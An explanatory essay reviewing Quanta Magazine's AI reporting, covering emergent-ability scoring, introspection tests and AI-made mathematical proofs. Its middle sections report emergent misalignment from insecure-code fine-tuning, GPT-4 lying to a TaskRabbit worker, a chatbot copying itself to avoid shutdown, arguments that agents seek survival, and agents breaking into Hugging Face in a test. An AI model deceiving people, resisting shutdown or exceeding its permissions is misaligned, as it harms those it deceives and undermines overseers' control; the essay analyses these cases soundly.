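### How scoring can produce a jump

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford University posted their paper making the challenge in late April 2023, about six weeks after the first article. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) covered it the following February. This follow-up was slow, but Quanta seems not to have published one at all after Andrew Saxe's group challenged the information bottleneck.

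This time Ornes opens with the earlier finding instead of a puzzle, because readers need to believe in the jumps before he can explain them away. His main example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 seemed unable to add until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. But the researchers had marked each answer as entirely right or entirely wrong. For 100 plus 278, the nearly correct answer 376 scored zero, the same as −9.34.

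If a model has the same chance, p, of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

The middle column rises steadily, but a researcher who looks only at the last column sees a model that can hardly add, then one that is right a third of the time, then one that usually succeeds. Longer answers make the jump sharper. With ten digits, the three results are about 0.1, 11 and 60 percent.

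Short tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each digit right 30 percent of the time gets a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero, and a researcher could easily conclude that it has no ability. Koyejo's team made both points, and found that when they gave credit for each digit, performance on addition improved gradually instead of jumping.

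### The replies, and where the question stands

Ornes gives critics of the Stanford paper more room than he gave doubters in 2023. Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities and worked on BIG-bench, argued that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. This is a fair point about usefulness, because a calculator that gets four digits out of five right is worthless, so for the user the skill does appear late and suddenly. It is weaker as a point about prediction, because a researcher who had tracked the individual digits could have seen the improvement coming.

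Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the paper does not explain in advance which measures will show a jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even when a task has only one step or when researchers use a continuous measure. If he is right, the p⁵ argument cannot account for them, since it needs several steps that must all succeed. Ornes doesn't give an example of such a task, so readers of the article can't judge how common they are. Wired later reprinted the piece under the headline *Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, which omits these doubts.

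Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. In the first article, Ornes defines emergent abilities as tasks that big models can complete and smaller ones can't. In the second, an emergent ability is one that undergoes "a sudden, unpredictable jump". Addition still meets the first definition, though it may not meet the second, and Ornes notes that nobody disputes that larger models can do things smaller ones can't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two similar meanings in an explainer, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. In the older sense, everything a neural network learns is emergent, because engineers design only its structure and training method. In the newer sense, the word applies only to skills that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

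Both articles end with an Anthropic researcher talking about safety. Ganguli says people develop an intuition about when to trust models by chatting with them. Tamkin asks how to avoid being surprised by the next generation of models. His question still matters despite the argument about scoring, because researchers can forecast quite well how accurately a larger model will predict the next word, but they can't tell from that which particular skills it will have.

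Later research has added another explanation for the jumps. In September 2025 Quanta Magazine interviewed Naomi Saphra, who thinks that researchers pay too much attention to finished models and too little to how they change during training. In a paper that year, Saphra, Rosie Zhao and their colleagues trained the same kind of model many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. The probability of learning it rose gradually with model size. A company that trains just one model of each size would see only failure followed by success. On this account, the jump in a particular model is real, even when measured with a continuous score, but when it appears depends partly on chance.

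The dispute about scoring has become part of a wider dispute about AI tests. In October 2026 Quanta Magazine interviewed Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarks and considers the standard tests for AI fundamentally broken but fixable.

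## The 2025 series on AI and the 2026 reporting on AI in mathematics

### A special series on science and AI

On April 30, 2025, Quanta Magazine released *Science, Promise and Peril in the Age of AI*, a special series of articles and visual pieces about how AI is changing science, mathematics and the people who work in them. According to the magazine, Michael Moyer, by then executive editor, led the series. Six writers contributed. The editors said they created the series because AI might now transform research in many of the sciences that had helped to create it.

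The first part, "Input", covers the origins of AI. It includes a glossary of 19 terms and an oral history of natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. In the oral history, 19 researchers describe what happened to their field when large language models arrived. Like the Cranmer interview, it relies on the judgment of people involved in the events, though having 19 speakers allows them to contradict one another.

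"Black Box" covers how neural networks work. An illustrated guide shows how one recognizes a cat. The network starts with a number for the brightness of each pixel. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces a score for "cat". Nobody writes a rule about ears or whiskers, which is why the finished network is so hard to explain. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* is about researchers who study language models with techniques inspired by neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine's summary. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and change every number in a network while it runs.

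The third part, "Output", covers the effects on science and mathematics. Its mathematics article described a project in which more than 50 people settled nearly all of 22 million possible implications between algebraic laws. "Some used AI," the writer noted, and called this a glimmer of AI-assisted research. On the day the article came out, Monticone (2025) complained in a post on the project's discussion board, *Quanta Magazine Article (2025-04-30)*, that readers might take "AI" to mean machine learning. Much of the project's automated work came from theorem provers, older programs that search for proofs by fixed rules. Such programs count as AI in the traditional sense, but few readers of a series about neural networks would have thought of them.

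### Two experiments on model behaviour

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports an accidental discovery at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its founder, Owain Evans, and his colleagues wanted to know how well language models understand their own tendencies. They fine-tuned some models, training them a little further on a small data set after their main training was finished. The first data set showed people choosing a 50 percent chance of $100 over a certain $50. Both options are worth $50 on average, so the choice shows a taste for risk. The models acquired that taste, and one described its approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking," although words like "risk" did not appear in the data.

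Next, the team trained a model on 6,000 examples of a programming request followed by code with a security flaw. None of the examples marked the code as unsafe. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. When the researchers asked harmless questions, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored, some answers praised the Nazis or called for AI to enslave humans. The team called this "emergent misalignment".

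The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on one selection of questions, but 5.9 percent on a larger group. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave them less often than the trained GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked it for code. Evans thought larger models might be more vulnerable, though three models from one company are weak evidence for a trend. Researchers at Imperial College London later reached a rate of 40 percent by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

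The article's account is more tentative than its headline. Evans says his team has no full explanation and that the models are "not coherent", since the same model gives both pleasant and malicious answers. Maarten Buyl of Ghent University, who was not involved, sees clear evidence of an alignment problem "that we aren't able to solve" and considers all current methods "highly superficial". But the article also reports that OpenAI researchers found that further fine-tuning can reverse the damage. This finding counts against Buyl's first claim but somewhat supports his second, because alignment is probably shallow if a small data set can spoil it and more training can restore it.

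Evans's models described themselves accurately, but that does not show that they could observe what was happening inside them. Ben Brubaker's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a more direct test, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers find another list, v, that corresponds to a concept such as "oceans", and add it to h while the model is running. The result is h + αv, where α sets the strength. Then they ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. With the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 answered yes and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post that re-examines the experiment.

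Brubaker begins with the dispute over human introspection, which some scholars link closely to consciousness and others consider an elaborate illusion. He writes that models could detect the injections "at least sometimes". His caution is justified because Lindsey (2026) called the ability "highly unreliable" in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

Other researchers doubt that this is introspection. Injecting "oceans" also makes a model more likely to use words about the sea, so it may answer correctly without noticing anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open-source models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering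 with their internal states from manipulation of the text they were reading, so they may notice only that something is odd.

A month after Quanta's article, Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran such experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. He adds that the models most likely to have the ability are inside the leading companies, where outsiders cannot test them.

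### The essay on scary stories

Quanta's columnists have more freedom to take a position. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 10, 2026, argues that current AI systems have no will to survive and that the stories in which they seem to have one are closer to marketing.

One of these stories comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha, hired a person through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about having a vision impairment. The columnist checked the transcripts. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. Four days after publication, Quanta corrected the essay's description of how the humans had guided the model, the same point on which the columnist had faulted Harari. The corrected version still supports the complaint,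 but nobody told GPT-4 to invent the impairment. The columnist explains the lie as statistically likely text, which may be right, but the lie still deceived the worker.

The other main target is Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The columnist responds by citing transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In them, a human instructs the model to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published safety document for Claude 4. The columnist does not establish that this paragraph and the transcripts describe the same test, and quotes nobody from Apollo.

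Hinton's argument in the essay is at least as strong as any in the published replies to it. He says that any agent that can set its own subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, so nobody has to give it a wish to survive. Melanie Mitchell responds that people do not behave like this. For example, someone sent for coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argues that a system cares about its survival only if its existence depends on what it does. This is true of a cell but not of a chatbot, which does not start to fall apart when it says the wrong words.

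Di Paolo's argument is about caring, but Hinton's does not depend on an AI caring about anything. A chess program protects its queen without having feelings about it, because losing the queen makes winning less likely. Mitchell's example shows that an intelligent agent need not take its subgoals to extremes, which weakens Hinton's prediction without refuting it. She also concedes that models with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

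In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Scientific American that this was "rogue" behaviour in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI had intended, and distinguished it from a model developing malicious goals of its own. The columnist sees no reason to fear a machine's will to live unless people tell it to act that way. That may be right, but agents can still do harm without a will to live.

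### AI as a producer of mathematics

Eight of the 18 AI-tagged items that Quanta published between March 4 and November 4, 2026, are about mathematics or proofs. Five of the eight appeared after the start of September, according to the magazine's dated list.

Quanta's April 2026 feature *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* devotes well over half its length to how particular results came about. In one project, four mathematicians tried 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and "evolves" them towards better solutions. The system slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the four, warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

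Another example is Ernest Ryu's work on a 1983 problem about Yurii Nesterov's method for minimizing a quantity. Gradient descent moves at each step in the direction that reduces the quantity fastest. Nesterov's method also carries momentum from earlier steps, which makes it faster but risks overshooting the minimum. Ryu, then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT for a proof that the method converges. ChatGPT repeatedly gave him flawed proofs, but he saved the correct parts and fed them back. A simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days.

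The article misstates which question was open. It says Nesterov could not prove that his method would reach the optimal value, but he proved this in 1983, showing that after k steps the height is above the minimum by at most a constant divided by k². The open question was whether the walker would also settle at one point. If the lowest ground is a flat valley floor, a walker could get ever closer to the minimum height while drifting along the valley forever. Ryu proved that the walker does settle at one point.

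The companies appear in the April feature mainly as suppliers of tools and jobs. The writer mentions that AlphaEvolve is not publicly available and that Ryu later joined OpenAI. Credit comes up once, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford University wonders whether an idea that came from reading an AI-written proof belongs to his team or to the model.

None of the mathematicians interviewed feared that their subject would become obsolete. Tao compared current AI to jumping robots that can clear a six-foot wall but are "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". Igor Pak of UCLA expected some of the hardest problems, such as whether π + e is a fraction, to stay open for centuries. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto expected that within 20 years AI would do mathematics that was in many ways better than any human's.

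Less than five months later, Konstantin Kakaes reported on one of the Everests in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. OpenAI announced on September 8 that 10,000 AI agents had found a blowup, and that the proof had passed a check in Lean. Tao's remark was about the AI of April, so the result did not strictly refute it, but few readers of the earlier feature would have expected the result by September. It does not resolve Pak's example, which is a different problem.

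Kakaes begins with the result and the computer check, then explains what a differential equation is. The headline credits "AI" with the result, while the summary credits "mathematicians at OpenAI". The summary also mentions a controversy. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. According to Smithsonian magazine, two scientists had been working on the problem when OpenAI assigned its agents to it.

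In *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (October 2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, Quanta's mathematics editor, briefly describes the Navier-Stokes result and then turns to the grief, confusion and fear that followed among mathematicians. Two days after the announcement, she joined about 150 students, postdocs and professors in a Berkeley classroom to hear Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math. In April, Ono had described "a rosy picture" for research but expressed deep concern about training. Now he told the audience that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist", and they interrupted every slide with questions. Ono has a stake in this forecast because his company sells the technology, but Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, also wrote that he never again expected to be needed to prove a theorem.

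Two days after the essay, Quanta covered three computer scientists who had rushed out their own milestone because of a rumoured AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, on October 19, returned to the mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is the claim that one coordinate of every important zero, the real part, is ½. Mathematicians had long known that the real part must be less than 1, but could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts are all at most some fixed number θ below 1. If so, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by no more than roughly x^θ.

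Quanta's summary stresses that human experts had unpacked this proof, "unlike other recent AI proofs". This matters for journalism as well as mathematics, because Lean can certify a proof that nobody has understood, and a writer needs someone who understands the proof to explain its idea. Quanta quoted two mathematicians in an article on a different proof, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had publicized. One had done enough of the computations to convince himself. The other cautioned that a formal version made people confident in the statement, but that the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

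The quasi-Riemann result held the record for only a month. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that on November 20, Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and published a Lean archive of 17 million lines.

Later in November, the magazine published *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a story centred on the companies' conduct. It expanded on a question Vakil had raised in passing in April. By November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. OpenAI signs its papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves authorship for people.

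In early December Quanta reported on rival proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI of the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but the proofs show that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of operations grows too fast. The more famous question of whether P equals NP was still open.

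### A sceptical story and what happened next

These proofs are a hard test for Anil Ananthaswamy's January 2025 article, *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. It is about compositional tasks, such as long multiplication, in which a program has to solve several smaller problems and combine the answers. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues had found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 percent of the time.

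Some decline is inevitable, because the first task involves nine single-digit multiplications and the second involves sixteen. If errors in these multiplications were independent and equally likely, a 59 percent success rate on the first task would mean that GPT-4 got each one right about 94 percent of the time, and it would have solved about 39 percent of the longer problems. Its accuracy fell much further than that, which suggests that it was not just following the same procedure with occasional slips.

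Ananthaswamy also reported mathematical proofs of a limit on what transformers can do. Binghui Peng and his colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer and questions such as "Who is Anna's grandparent?", which require looking up a parent twice. A list of one parent for each of n people contains about n log₂ n bits of information, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 people. The layer can pass only a limited number of bits to the place where it produces its answer. If it passes on 128 numbers of 16 bits each, it passes only 2,048 bits, too few to answer every such question reliably. Peng and two other researchers later extended the result to transformers with any fixed number of layers, whose size must grow with the length of the text to handle a long enough chain of lookups.

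The theorems apply to a transformer that has to answer at once. They do not rule out that a larger network could solve a problem of a given size, and they do not cover chain-of-thought, which Ananthaswamy mentioned as a way around the limit. A model that writes out its steps can look up Anna's parent, write down the name, then look up that person's parent. A model can also write a program and let an ordinary computer do the arithmetic, as AlphaEvolve does.

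AI systems have since completed much longer chains of dependent steps. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in February 2026, models entered in a challenge called First Proof solved more than half of ten research-level questions. The Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs came later in 2026, with Lean checking each step. Whether this counts as "reasoning" is still "far from settled", according to Quanta's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

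The theorems in Ananthaswamy's article are still correct, but the headline wrongly applied them to "chatbot software". Chatbots can write out their working and use other programs, so they are not limited to what a transformer can do in a single pass.
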